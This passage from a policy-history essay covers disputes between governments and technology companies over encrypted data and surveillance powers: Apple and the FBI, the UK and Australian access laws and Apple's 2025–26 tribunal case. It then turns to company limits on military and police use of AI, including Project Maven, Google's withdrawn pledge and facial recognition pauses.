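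Apple also complained that the FBI had gone to a judge instead of Congress. A few days later Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, asked the government to move the debate to Congress (Zillman, 2016, *Apple's Tim Cook Says the iPhone Encryption Debate Should Shift to Congress*). Apple suggested that a commission of experts study the question, but it did not ask for any particular law or need one.

### The All Writs Act and the New York ruling

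The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Courts had since used it at least 70 times to make Apple unlock phones, and Apple had helped draft the wording of such orders.

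That changed in October 2015, when James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, received a routine government request about a drug dealer's iPhone and asked Apple whether it objected. Apple did, and on 29 February 2016, thirteen days after the California order, Orenstein (2016) refused the request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. The phone ran older software that Apple could have opened without writing anything new, so the government had lost while asking for much less than it had in California.

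The main disagreement was about what Congress's silence meant. The Justice Department argued that a court could order anything Congress had not forbidden. Orenstein replied that, on this view, a judge could grant a power that the president had requested and every member of Congress had voted against, because voting down a bill does not forbid anything. He thought Congress had considered what companies must do for the police, in CALEA and other laws, and had chosen not to impose this duty on companies like Apple. Part of his evidence was CALEA's encryption clause, which excuses carriers from breaking most of their customers' encryption.

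Orenstein also noted that the government's request reached the court on 8 October 2015, the day the FBI's director, James Comey, told the Senate that the administration was "not seeking legislation at this time". He concluded that the government expected to do better in court, where such requests had always been secret, than in an open debate. But a magistrate judge's ruling binds no other court, and the government appealed. It dropped the case in April 2016, after someone gave it the passcode.

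### What the public thought

The Apple dispute was highly public. According to Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016), three-quarters of Americans had heard of the order within a week. 51% thought Apple should unlock the phone, while 38% thought it should not. Republicans and Democrats answered almost identically.

Other polls found the opposite. In *Ipsos / Reuters Poll Data* (2016), 46% agreed with Apple's position and 35% disagreed. In a March Wall Street Journal/NBC poll of 1,200 voters, 47% opposed Apple cooperating and 42% were in favour (Chew, 2016, *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America*).

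Question wording probably explains much of the gap. The Reuters interviewers described Apple's fear that it would have to help in future cases and that hackers would benefit. Pew's interviewers gave one argument from each side, but they asked about "unlocking" the phone, which WGBH (2016) pointed out was not quite what the judge had ordered. Whichever poll was most accurate, public opinion gave members of Congress no clear reason to vote either way.

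### How the FBI opened the phone

On 21 March 2016, the day before a court hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown it a possible way to unlock the iPhone. A week later it said it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The court issued its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) the next day. In 2021 the Washington Post identified the outside party as Azimuth Security, an Australian company.

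Many people suspected that the FBI had been able to open the phone all along and had gone to court to set a precedent. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, concluded that this was not true. Comey's testimony that the FBI needed Apple's help was accurate because nobody there had a working method at the time, though the FBI had not looked very hard for one.

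The FBI unit responsible for extracting evidence from phones had asked other parts of the government what they already had, but did not ask whether any outside companies were working on the problem. Another unit, which did hacking for national security cases, knew a company that was almost 90% of the way to a solution. That unit's chief heard about the difficulty only around 11 February, five days before the court order, and then asked the company to hurry. The company finished about a month later. The FBI told the inspector general that the company had acted without any prompting, but three officials contradicted this in their testimony.

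The chief of the phone unit was not pleased with the solution and admitted asking his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Amy Hess, who oversaw both units, had worried that he was keeping quiet about a solution to win a ruling against Apple, but the inspector general found no evidence that he had hidden one. At least one official seems to have preferred a precedent to the data, but Hess had pressed her staff to find another way in, so it would be wrong to attribute this preference to the whole FBI.

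No appeals court decided whether the All Writs Act allows such an order. Apple left its software unchanged and the government did not abandon its legal theory, so either could resume the dispute over another phone.

### The bills that died

| Proposal | What it would have done | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| New York and California phone bills (2015–2016) | Fined companies $2,500 for each phone sold that they could not unlock | Neither passed its first committee |
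| Digital Security Commission Act (2016), by Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Mark Warner | Set up a 16-member expert commission to report within a year | No committee vote |
| Compliance with Court Orders Act (2016), by Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein | Required companies to deliver readable data, or help to obtain it, whenever a court ordered it | Published as a draft, never introduced |
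| EARN IT Act (2020, 2022, 2023), by Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal | Exposed online services to more lawsuits over child sexual abuse images | Approved in committee all three times, no vote in the full Senate |
| Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act (2020), by Graham and Senators Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn | Required large device makers and online services to be able to decrypt data for a warrant | No committee vote |

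Burr and Feinstein, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote the draft bill that responded most directly to Apple. They released it in April 2016, two weeks after the FBI had opened Farook's phone, so the urgency had gone. The White House declined to support it, Ron Wyden promised a filibuster, and Reuters reported the next month that even the intelligence agencies were lukewarm. The draft covered nearly every company that made software or devices, and it did not explain how a company without a key could produce readable data.

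The commission was a milder proposal, close to what Apple later asked for. McCaul and Warner had announced the idea in December 2015, two months before the court order. It stalled partly because two House committees instead set up their own working group on encryption, which advised Congress in December 2016 not to weaken encryption.

The state bills also predated the dispute. New York's dated from 2015, and California's came a month before the court order. Both states would have had trouble enforcing a ban on phones that people could buy in neighboring states. California's bill failed in April 2016 when no one on the committee would move it forward.

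In December 2019 a Saudi trainee killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Attorney General William Barr publicly criticised Apple for not unlocking the gunman's two iPhones, and the FBI again got into the phones without Apple's help. The sponsors of the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act cited this case when they introduced their bill in June 2020. All the sponsors were Republicans, it was an election year, and Democrats held the House majority.

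The EARN IT Act did better because it did not mention encryption at first. Under the original version, a government commission would have written "best practices" that online services had to follow to keep their legal protection. Critics expected the commission to discourage encryption. In July 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee made the practices voluntary, added some protection for encryption, and approved the bill 22 to 0. Despite unanimous committee votes, it got no floor time, which is scarce, and Wyden and others remained opposed. The bill had more to do with Facebook's plans to encrypt its messages than with Apple's phones.

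The companies' allies also introduced bills, to forbid compulsory backdoors or to stop states from passing their own rules, but these never left committee. In 2014 and 2015 the House voted by wide margins for a spending amendment that barred the NSA and the CIA from using money to press companies for backdoors and restricted searches of Section 702 data. It rejected the same amendment by 222 to 198 in June 2016, four days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, apparently because the shooting swayed more members than Apple's campaign had.

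Apple therefore won the dispute without a statute, so there is no law whose terms or durability can be assessed. The standoff prompted at most one of the five proposals in the table, the Burr-Feinstein draft. The idea behind that draft, that companies must keep a way in for the police, goes back to the Clipper chip.

### Why Congress acted only for Microsoft

Far more people followed the Apple dispute than the Microsoft one, but only the Microsoft dispute led to a law, so publicity can't explain the difference. The CLOUD Act passed with little public notice at the end of a spending bill, which fits Culpepper's argument that companies have more influence over laws that voters ignore. The companies accepted most of the Justice Department's text but got their own clause into it.

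The president's position explains more. Trump's administration supported the CLOUD Act, and Obama's declined to support the Burr-Feinstein draft. But White House support, though helpful, was not enough. The Trump administration also wanted access to encrypted phones, and Barr campaigned for it, but the 2020 bill did not pass.

A must-pass bill was not enough either. Congress passed spending and defence bills every year from 2016 to 2020, and any of them could have carried an encryption provision, but nobody had one that enough members would accept. The CLOUD Act passed in seven weeks without a committee vote because it was attached to a spending bill, which may also be why it passed in 2018 at all. But attaching it worked only because the act's likely opponents had already agreed to it.

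The government and the companies agreed because both were unhappy with existing law. The appeals ruling had denied the government evidence, and the companies were getting different rulings from different courts. The companies also feared that obeying an American warrant would mean breaking European law. That fear was mostly about the future, since the Justice Department knew of no actual conflict as of 2016, but the companies had reason to take seriously a strict new European privacy law due to take effect in May 2018. Both sides could benefit from a new law, and a reasonable bargain was available.

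Apple had no such reason to bargain. The law already allowed it to sell phones it could not open, and every proposed bill would have made its position worse. Congress could have offered it only a guarantee against future orders, which was not valuable enough to justify a backdoor. The government's need was also less pressing than it seemed, since it could pay to get into many phones. There was little room for an engineering compromise either. Moving emails from Dublin to New York doesn't expose anyone else's emails, but most security experts thought that any reliable way into encrypted phones would put all users at some risk.

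The appeals ruling may have been the main reason Congress acted in Microsoft's case, and Congress might have responded to Apple too if the FBI had lost in a higher court. That would match what happened after the rulings of 1970 and 2022, but we can't test it because the FBI withdrew first. I doubt that a loss would have been enough. After the Philadelphia ruling and others like it, judges and companies alike could see that the Microsoft question needed one national answer, whereas a loss for the FBI would have left the country with the rule Apple already preferred.

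The CLOUD Act gives some support to this explanation. Under the Act, an agreement with a foreign country can neither require companies to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it. The sponsors addressed encryption, the subject of the Apple dispute, without settling it, probably because any other wording would have lost them the support of either the companies or the police. The clause restricts only these agreements, so it did not prevent Britain from later demanding access to Apple's encrypted backups under British law.

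## Britain and Australia, 2016–2026

The American bills on access to encrypted data all failed, but British governments face fewer obstacles to passing laws. Ministers sit in Parliament and usually lead a party with a majority in the House of Commons. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them. In July 2014 the government took a surveillance bill through all its Commons stages in one day, by a final vote of 449 to 33, according to UK Parliament's *MPs debated Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill* (2014). Australia's system is similar, but its elected Senate is powerful and the government usually lacks a majority there.

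Britain and Australia both passed access laws within ten years of Snowden's leaks, as would be expected if those obstacles explain why Congress never passed one.

### The Investigatory Powers Act 2016

An earlier British plan, the Communications Data Bill, would have made companies keep more records of what people did online. Computing's *Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter warn home secretary over surveillance plans* reported a leaked letter in which the five American companies told Theresa May, the home secretary who wanted the bill, that they would not cooperate. But it was the Liberal Democrats, the smaller party in the coalition government, who stopped the bill in 2013. The Conservatives won a majority of their own in 2015, and six months later the Home Office published a draft of a larger bill.

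By then the government also needed a new law, partly because the surveillance law that Parliament had rushed through in 2014 was due to expire at the end of 2016. Campaigners had sued over British surveillance after Snowden's leaks, and the government had gradually admitted to powers it had kept secret. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) traces the 2016 reforms partly to those admissions.

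The draft let the home secretary order companies to maintain the ability to remove encryption they had applied. Regulations from 2002 already allowed similar orders to phone and internet companies. Apple objected in December 2015 (DW's *Apple against UK online spy law*, 2015), arguing that companies "should remain free to implement strong encryption" (ITPro's *Apple mauls UK government over online surveillance*). Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo asked the government to state explicitly that it did not intend to weaken encryption (The Register's *Oh UK.gov. Say you're not for weakened encryption*, 2016). Apple then joined the other five in written evidence that accepted the need for a new law but criticised the encryption power, The Independent reported.

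The power stayed in the bill, which the Commons approved by 444 votes to 69. The concessions went mostly to the Labour Party, which had votes to trade, unlike the companies. Its home affairs spokesman, Andy Burnham, had bargained with May before the vote. The concessions included an independent review of bulk surveillance, according to Engadget's *Investigatory Powers Bill gets vote of approval from MPs* (2016). Burnham claimed seven major concessions and told a critic that "those who adopted blanket opposition got nothing", Tech Monitor reported. The government could have passed the bill in the Commons without Labour, but a wide margin made trouble in the Lords less likely.

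### How a technical capability notice works

A **technical capability notice** orders a company to build or keep the means of helping with surveillance warrants. It does not authorise any surveillance, so the police or an intelligence agency still needs a warrant or another authorisation to obtain someone's data. Part 9 of the Act sets out the procedure.

1. The home secretary consults the company and considers the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible.

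2. If the home secretary considers the notice necessary and proportionate, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, reviews that conclusion. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, which test whether a decision was lawful and rational rather than whether it was the best one.

3. The company must comply, and neither it nor its staff may reveal that the notice exists without the home secretary's permission. The home secretary can go to court to enforce both duties.

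4. The company can send the notice back for review. A Technical Advisory Board considers the technical demands and the cost, and a Judicial Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. The home secretary then revokes, changes or confirms it, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the most senior of the commissioners, must approve a changed or confirmed notice.

5. A company that still objects can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears claims about surveillance, often in secret.

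The review gives a company a hearing, but the minister who issued the notice also decides the review.

Britain's encryption rule is much stricter than the American one. CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt messages if it holds no key. In Britain, a notice can require a company to remove "electronic protection" that it applied, and the home secretary only has to consider feasibility and cost. British law also covers more businesses. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) counts providers of messaging apps and cloud storage as telecommunications operators, and says that hotels and airport lounges offering customers internet access may also qualify.

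### The 2024 amendments

In 2023 the Home Office proposed to strengthen the notice system. A company did not have to comply with a notice while the home secretary reviewed it, so in the meantime it could release a new encrypted product that made compliance harder.

In its public response, *Revised Notices Regimes in the Investigatory Powers Act* (2023), Apple told the Home Office that the 2016 Act already gave it "extraordinary powers", including secret orders to insert backdoors. Apple also threatened to withdraw iMessage and FaceTime from Britain. CCIA, an American technology trade body, told MPs that the most affected services might leave the country. techUK, a British trade body, asked them to remove the home secretary's power to extend a review unilaterally, or at least to give clear examples of when it could be used.

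Parliament passed the amendments in April 2024 with their central idea intact. During a review, a company still does not have to comply, but it may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. The review period is 180 days, and the home secretary then has further time to decide. The home secretary can extend that second period alone in "exceptional circumstances", so techUK did not get what it wanted.

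The amendments also created notification notices, which require a company to tell the Home Office about certain planned changes before making them. The home secretary can give one only to a company that has helped with warrants or other demands under the Act. Services with no more than 10,000 users are exempt, and so are updates that only fix software defects. But the amendments also limited technical capability notices, which now expire after two years unless the home secretary renews them with a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

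### Apple's encrypted backups

Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so it can open a backup when it receives a warrant. Since 2022 it has also offered Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys only on the customer's devices. In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice covering data protected by this setting. The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February.

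The notice applied to Apple's customers worldwide. According to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, Apple had to remove its encryption where that was "reasonably practicable". Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain, and it challenged the notice at the tribunal.

The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal ruled that the public could know who the parties were and what the case was about (Hogarth and Milford, 2025). Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals then brought their own claim.

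American pressure had more influence than the tribunal. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. On 20 July 2025 the Financial Times quoted a British official as saying the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". A month later Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor to Americans' data.

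The retreat was narrower than it sounded, because in September 2025 the Home Office issued a second notice, reportedly limited to British users. Two senior British figures told the Financial Times that the US administration was no longer pressing for its withdrawal. Apple's first claim ended in October because of what the tribunal called a "change in circumstances", but Apple did not restore the feature (EFF, 2025). It was also unclear how Apple could tell a British customer from an American living in London (Computer Weekly, *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*). American pressure therefore seems to have protected Americans but done almost nothing for the British public.

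### The tribunal's ruling in November 2026

In July 2026 Apple brought a second claim, and the government still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom-of-information law, had ruled in February that the Home Office could give this answer to a member of the public who asked about the notice (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

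Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the vice president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the issue in further detail with Congress (quoted in Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2026). The members of Congress who might have legislated in response therefore knew less than the officials who were negotiating.

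The tribunal heard arguments in September in three parts. The public could attend the first, the campaign groups had to leave for the second, and Apple had to leave for the third. On 19 November the judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They rejected the claim that saying so would harm national security, partly because "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026). *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) reports that the government had produced no assessment that the April 2025 disclosures had done any damage.

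Keenan and Basri say the ruling was the first in which a British court or tribunal confirmed the existence of a surveillance order of this kind against the government's wishes. That makes it important for open justice, but it does not settle whether the notice is lawful. The tribunal expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, and parts of the hearing will be secret.

After the ruling, the government openly defended the notice. A spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, and that such decisions should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

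None of this has changed the statute. The notice power was still in force in the official text of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016) that was current to August 2026. The dispute did not slow the 2024 amendments on notices either. In June 2025, four months after Apple withdrew its feature, a minister presented the regulations that put them into effect (Hansard, 2025). Labour, which had bargained over the original Act in opposition, was by then in government and using it.

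### Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018

In July 2017 Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, announced a plan modelled on the British Act. When a reporter asked whether the mathematics of encryption would make the plan unworkable, he replied that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". The government published a draft in August 2018 and introduced a bill on 20 September.

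The bill gave agencies three ways to seek help from a company:

- A *technical assistance request* is voluntary, and protects a company that helps from some lawsuits.
- A *technical assistance notice* compels a company to give help that it is already able to give.
- A *technical capability notice* compels a company to build something new so that it can help.

The head of an agency can issue an assistance notice, while the Attorney-General issues capability notices with the communications minister's approval. A company that disobeys either kind of notice faces a fine of up to about A$10 million.

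Apple called the bill "dangerously ambiguous" in evidence to the parliamentary committee on intelligence and security. Other technology companies, cryptographers and civil-liberties groups also opposed it. The committee was still taking evidence when a man stabbed three people in Melbourne on 9 November, killing one. Ministers then pressed the committee to finish early so that the law would be in place before Christmas.

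The committee reported on 5 December. The next morning, on Parliament's last sitting day of the year, the government produced 173 amendments, and the House of Representatives passed the bill. Labor, the main opposition party, had planned further amendments in the Senate. But the House had adjourned, partly because the government feared losing an unrelated vote on medical care for refugees. Any change by the Senate would therefore have delayed the law until February. Labor dropped its amendments in return for a promise to consider them in the new year, and the Senate passed the bill 44 to 12.

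The Act forbids a notice that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products or stop it from fixing one. The government's first draft already included this ban, so the companies did not win it in the final negotiations. That draft did not define the term, and the definition came out of Labor's bargaining that December. A weakness is systemic if it affects "a whole class of technology", but not if the company introduces it selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The amendments also count a weakness as systemic if it would probably endanger the security of other people's information.

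In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to remove the passcode protections on one phone. If Australia made a similar demand, the government could argue that the software would be lawful because it would run on only one suspect's phone, and Apple could reply that the tool itself endangers everyone else. No Australian court has settled which reading of the law is correct, and neither side has had much reason to test it, because the agencies have relied on voluntary requests.

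The Home Affairs department's annual reports record seven voluntary requests in 2018–19 and eleven in 2019–20, and no compulsory notices in either year. Those figures exclude ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. Agencies may have used the powers sparingly, as supporters argued they would, or companies may have agreed to requests because a compulsory notice could follow, or both. Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, said in 2024 that he would use the compulsory powers if companies did not cooperate.

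Reviews have done little to change the Act. Labor introduced a bill to repair it in December 2019, but the bill lapsed. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of national security laws, recommended that a tribunal, instead of agency heads and the Attorney-General, approve compulsory notices. He also wanted a clearer definition of a systemic weakness. In 2021 the parliamentary committee supported keeping the powers, with more safeguards. Labor's best chance to change the text was before the 2018 vote, when the government needed its support in the Senate.

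### The French vote of March 2025

The French government proposed going nearly as far as Britain and lost. The Senate had added a clause to a drug trafficking bill that would have made encrypted messaging services give intelligence agencies access to suspects' messages, and Bruno Retailleau, the interior minister, defended it. One version of the idea was to add an invisible police participant to a conversation, which would leave the encryption intact but mislead users about who could read their messages.

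Signal, an encrypted messaging service, said it would leave France rather than comply. Cryptographers, digital-rights groups and a former head of the state's cybersecurity agency also objected. A committee of the National Assembly removed the clause, and on the night of 20 March the full Assembly voted 119 to 24 against restoring it. Parliament passed the rest of the bill the next month.

The National Assembly had been without a majority since the elections of July 2024, so ministers could not rely on party discipline, and some of their usual allies opposed the clause. Legislators were therefore free to act on technical arguments similar to those that had failed in Britain and Australia. It is hard to say how much Signal's threat added, because security experts with no commercial interest in the result were making the same case.

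### Why the state usually gets its text

| | Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | British amendments (2024) | Assistance and Access Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a statute follow? | Yes, after companies objected to the draft | Yes, after Apple and trade bodies objected | Yes, after companies objected to the bill |
| On whose terms? | The government's, with concessions to Labour | The government's | The government's, with a definition that Labor negotiated |
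| Did it last five years? | Yes | Too early to say | Yes |
| Did a public company dispute cause it? | No; Snowden's leaks, an expiring law and the Home Office's own plans did | No; the Home Office had already proposed it | No; the government had already announced it |

Apple's dispute over its backups does not belong in the table because no statute has followed it. The dispute may still produce a ruling that binds the Home Office, but Parliament could respond with another amendment, as Congress did after several American rulings.

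In the United States a company can defeat a bill by persuading one committee chair or 41 senators, but in Britain it normally has to persuade the government or enough government MPs to remove its majority. The opposition can win changes, especially where the government doesn't control an upper house, but in 2016 and 2018 it also wanted to look strong on terrorism. The French vote supports this explanation, although it is only one vote and France could also learn from the British experience. Party control speeds up only the laws a government wants, so a British government could pass a ban on backdoors just as quickly, but no home secretary has asked for one.

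The main form of pressure left to companies in these countries is withdrawing a product. It worked best before the government had issued a notice. In 2023 WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave Britain over a clause in the Online Safety Bill that could require them to scan private messages. The government kept the clause, but a minister told Parliament that the regulator could use it only when the technology was feasible.

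Withdrawing a single feature puts much less pressure on a government. Apple avoided building a backdoor by ending Advanced Data Protection for new British customers, but it can now open those customers' backups. Martin suggests that this effectively complied with the notice. Apple has brought a second claim, so it apparently does not regard the matter as settled, but the Home Office already has much of the access it wanted in Britain.

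## Companies limit military and police use of AI, 2018–2025

In the disputes over encryption and stored data, companies resisted government demands for their customers' information. From 2018, some also faced objections, often from their own staff, to selling to the government. A company that objects to how the army or police will use its product can usually stop selling it or announce limits on its use. Either is much quicker than passing a law, but neither binds competitors.

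### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied AI that flagged images in thousands of hours of footage for people to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). Many Google employees objected when they found out.

Google employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking it to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology. About 3,100 people had signed the letter when it became public on 4 April 2018. The count later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). More than a dozen employees resigned, according to an article co-written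 by the philosopher Peter Asaro.

The signatories acknowledged that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part in Maven, but argued that this made the work no less risky for Google because of its "direct reach into the lives of billions of users" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). That is a good argument about Google's reputation, but the Pentagon still had other suppliers.

At the start of June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A few days later, it published a set of AI principles (CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* carries the Associated Press report). Google promised not to design or deploy four kinds of AI:

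- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to;
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles may not have ruled out even Maven, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software that sorts video is not to injure anyone.

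The Pentagon continued the project without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the military, took over a central part of it, Business Insider reported in 2019. In May 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version, the Maven Smart System.

No statute followed that limited what Maven or similar systems could do. In the NDAA it passed in August 2018, Congress directed the Defense Department to speed up its adoption of AI and created an expert commission, which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, later chaired. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, but like Directive 3000.09, these are internal policy. There is therefore no statute whose terms or durability can be assessed.

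Maven also barely counts as a standoff. Google had accepted the work, left because its own staff objected, and never publicly argued that the Pentagon was wrong. The staff had asked for a company policy, not a law, and once Google had given them most of what they wanted, the people who cared most about the issue had little reason to go to Congress. This is the clearest case here of a company's limit removing pressure for legislation, but Congress probably would not have acted anyway, because it was mostly worried that AI was being adopted too slowly.

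### Google drops its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles with a version that no longer listed uses it would not pursue. Asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). President Trump had taken office two weeks earlier and quickly rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety.

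Google's *Responsible AI* post gave two reasons for the change. AI had become a general-purpose technology that countless organisations were building on, and there was a "global competition" for leadership in it, which democracies should win. Google dropped the specific bans on weapons and surveillance but kept parts of the old list in softer form. It would still weigh benefits against risks and "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also said it would consider whether a project needed custom development or could use widely available technology, which suggests a more relaxed attitude to customers who buy standard products.

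Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, long enough for a statute to pass the five-year test. But the company could end it without giving notice or winning a vote.

### Microsoft asks for a law

In June 2018, critics noticed an old Microsoft blog post about the company's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The post mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition, which identifies people by comparing the measurements of a face with a database. Microsoft found that the contract covered email and other office software, but some people still wanted the company to cancel it.

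A month later, Microsoft asked Congress to regulate facial recognition, starting with a bipartisan expert commission (*Facial recognition technology*, 2018). It argued that limits set by companies were "an inadequate substitute" for decisions by elected representatives, and would be less effective because governments could buy from companies that didn't hold back. Microsoft was also turning down some customers itself. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said at Stanford that it had refused to supply the technology to a Californian police agency that wanted to check the face of everyone its officers stopped.

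In December 2018 Smith said a facial recognition law should let police track a particular person through public places only with a court order, or in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft says it is time for government regulation of facial recognition*. He also announced principles that Microsoft would follow.

Congress did not set up the commission, but Microsoft's home state, Washington, was more receptive. Its legislature considered but did not pass a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019. The next year Joe Nguyen, a state senator, sponsored a bill to regulate the technology. He was also a senior program manager at Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Washington state passes Microsoft-approved facial recognition laws* (2020), and Microsoft lobbied hard for the bill. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280*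 (2020) lists only two people who testified for it before the House technology committee, Nguyen and a Microsoft representative.

### What Washington's law requires

Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition* requires a state or local agency to publish a report on a facial recognition system's purpose, error rates and likely effects on civil rights before using it. The agency must hold at least three community meetings, and it must publish the final report at least 90 days before using the system. The supplier must let outsiders test the system for accuracy and for differences in performance between groups, such as races or sexes. If the tests find material unfair differences, the supplier has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce them.

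Police need a warrant to use facial recognition to follow someone's movements over time or to identify people in live video, except in an emergency. A court can also allow these uses to find a missing person or identify a dead one. A match alone cannot establish probable cause, and the agency must tell a defendant before trial that it used the technology. If an agency uses facial recognition in decisions about matters such as housing or jobs, a trained person with the power to change the decision must review it.

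The warrant rule is close to what Smith had proposed 15 months earlier. The House had wanted a stricter law that let injured people sue, required elected bodies such as city councils to approve an agency's plans, and extended the rules to private companies, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation. The Senate refused, according to Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*, and on 12 March 2020 the House (53 to 43) and Senate (27 to 21) passed a compromise without any of those three provisions. Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March but vetoed a task force to study the technology, saying that the budget did not fund it (Inside Privacy's *Washington Enacts New Facial Recognition Law*).

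The ACLU of Washington, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, had wanted a moratorium and opposed the bill. It made four main objections:

1. Communities would get to decide how agencies used the technology, but not whether they used it at all.
2. Nothing would happen to an agency that broke the rules.
3. Agencies could use face matching to deny people housing, health care or food, as long as a person reviewed the decision.
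4. The warrant rule covered only three uses and left the others free.

The second objection is the most serious, because the House had written an enforcement clause and the final law dropped it. The fourth is also largely right. Police may compare a face from last week's footage with a database without a warrant, as long as they don't then track the person. The ACLU of Washington overstated one point when it said agencies could use the technology while still writing their reports. The statute requires the report first, though it excuses agencies with contracts in place on 1 July 2021 until they renew them. The state's sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the bill, because they thought it restricted the police too much.

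In Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, Smith praised Washington State for moving past a debate about whether to ban the technology. The ACLU objected to moving past that debate.

### Three pauses in four days

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. Facial recognition made more mistakes with darker-skinned people, so companies that sold it came under pressure. On 8 June IBM told members of Congress that it was leaving the general-purpose facial recognition business (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its system, Rekognition, and said it hoped this would give Congress enough time to pass rules (Michigan Public, 2020).

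Microsoft followed on 11 June, promising not to sell facial recognition software to American police departments until there was a national law. It wasn't supplying any at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so it gave up no existing business. Smith also warned that the public would be no safer if responsible companies left the market to others, and said that "we need Congress to act" (Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*). Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from the internet, was already one such competitor. It told the New York Times in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year.

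Congress considered two bills that would have limited federal use of facial recognition but enacted neither. The first was a police reform bill in which House Democrats included several limits, such as a ban on using the technology with body cameras. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but it died in the Senate, mainly over the legal immunity of police officers. The second would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition unless Congress explicitly authorised it, and withheld some grants from states and cities that used it. It stalled in 2020 and 2021, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Intro Bill to Ban Government Use of Facial Recognition* (2023). Senator Ed Markey and four colleagues reintroduced it in March 2023, but it did not get past the Judiciary Committee before that Congress ended.

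Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021 without explaining why. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition (FedScoop, *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*). Amazon denied that it had relaxed the pause, which it said applied to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, and added that Rekognition had many other functions (WinBuzzer, *FBI Adopts Amazon Rekognition for Image Analysis in Project Tyr*, 2024). IBM drew a similar distinction after The Verge reported in 2023 that it had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometric system, including face matching, for the British Home Office. IBM said this was not general-purpose facial recognition. Both companies may have kept to the exact wording of their commitments, but each had written its own commitment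 and was the only one entitled to interpret it.

### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

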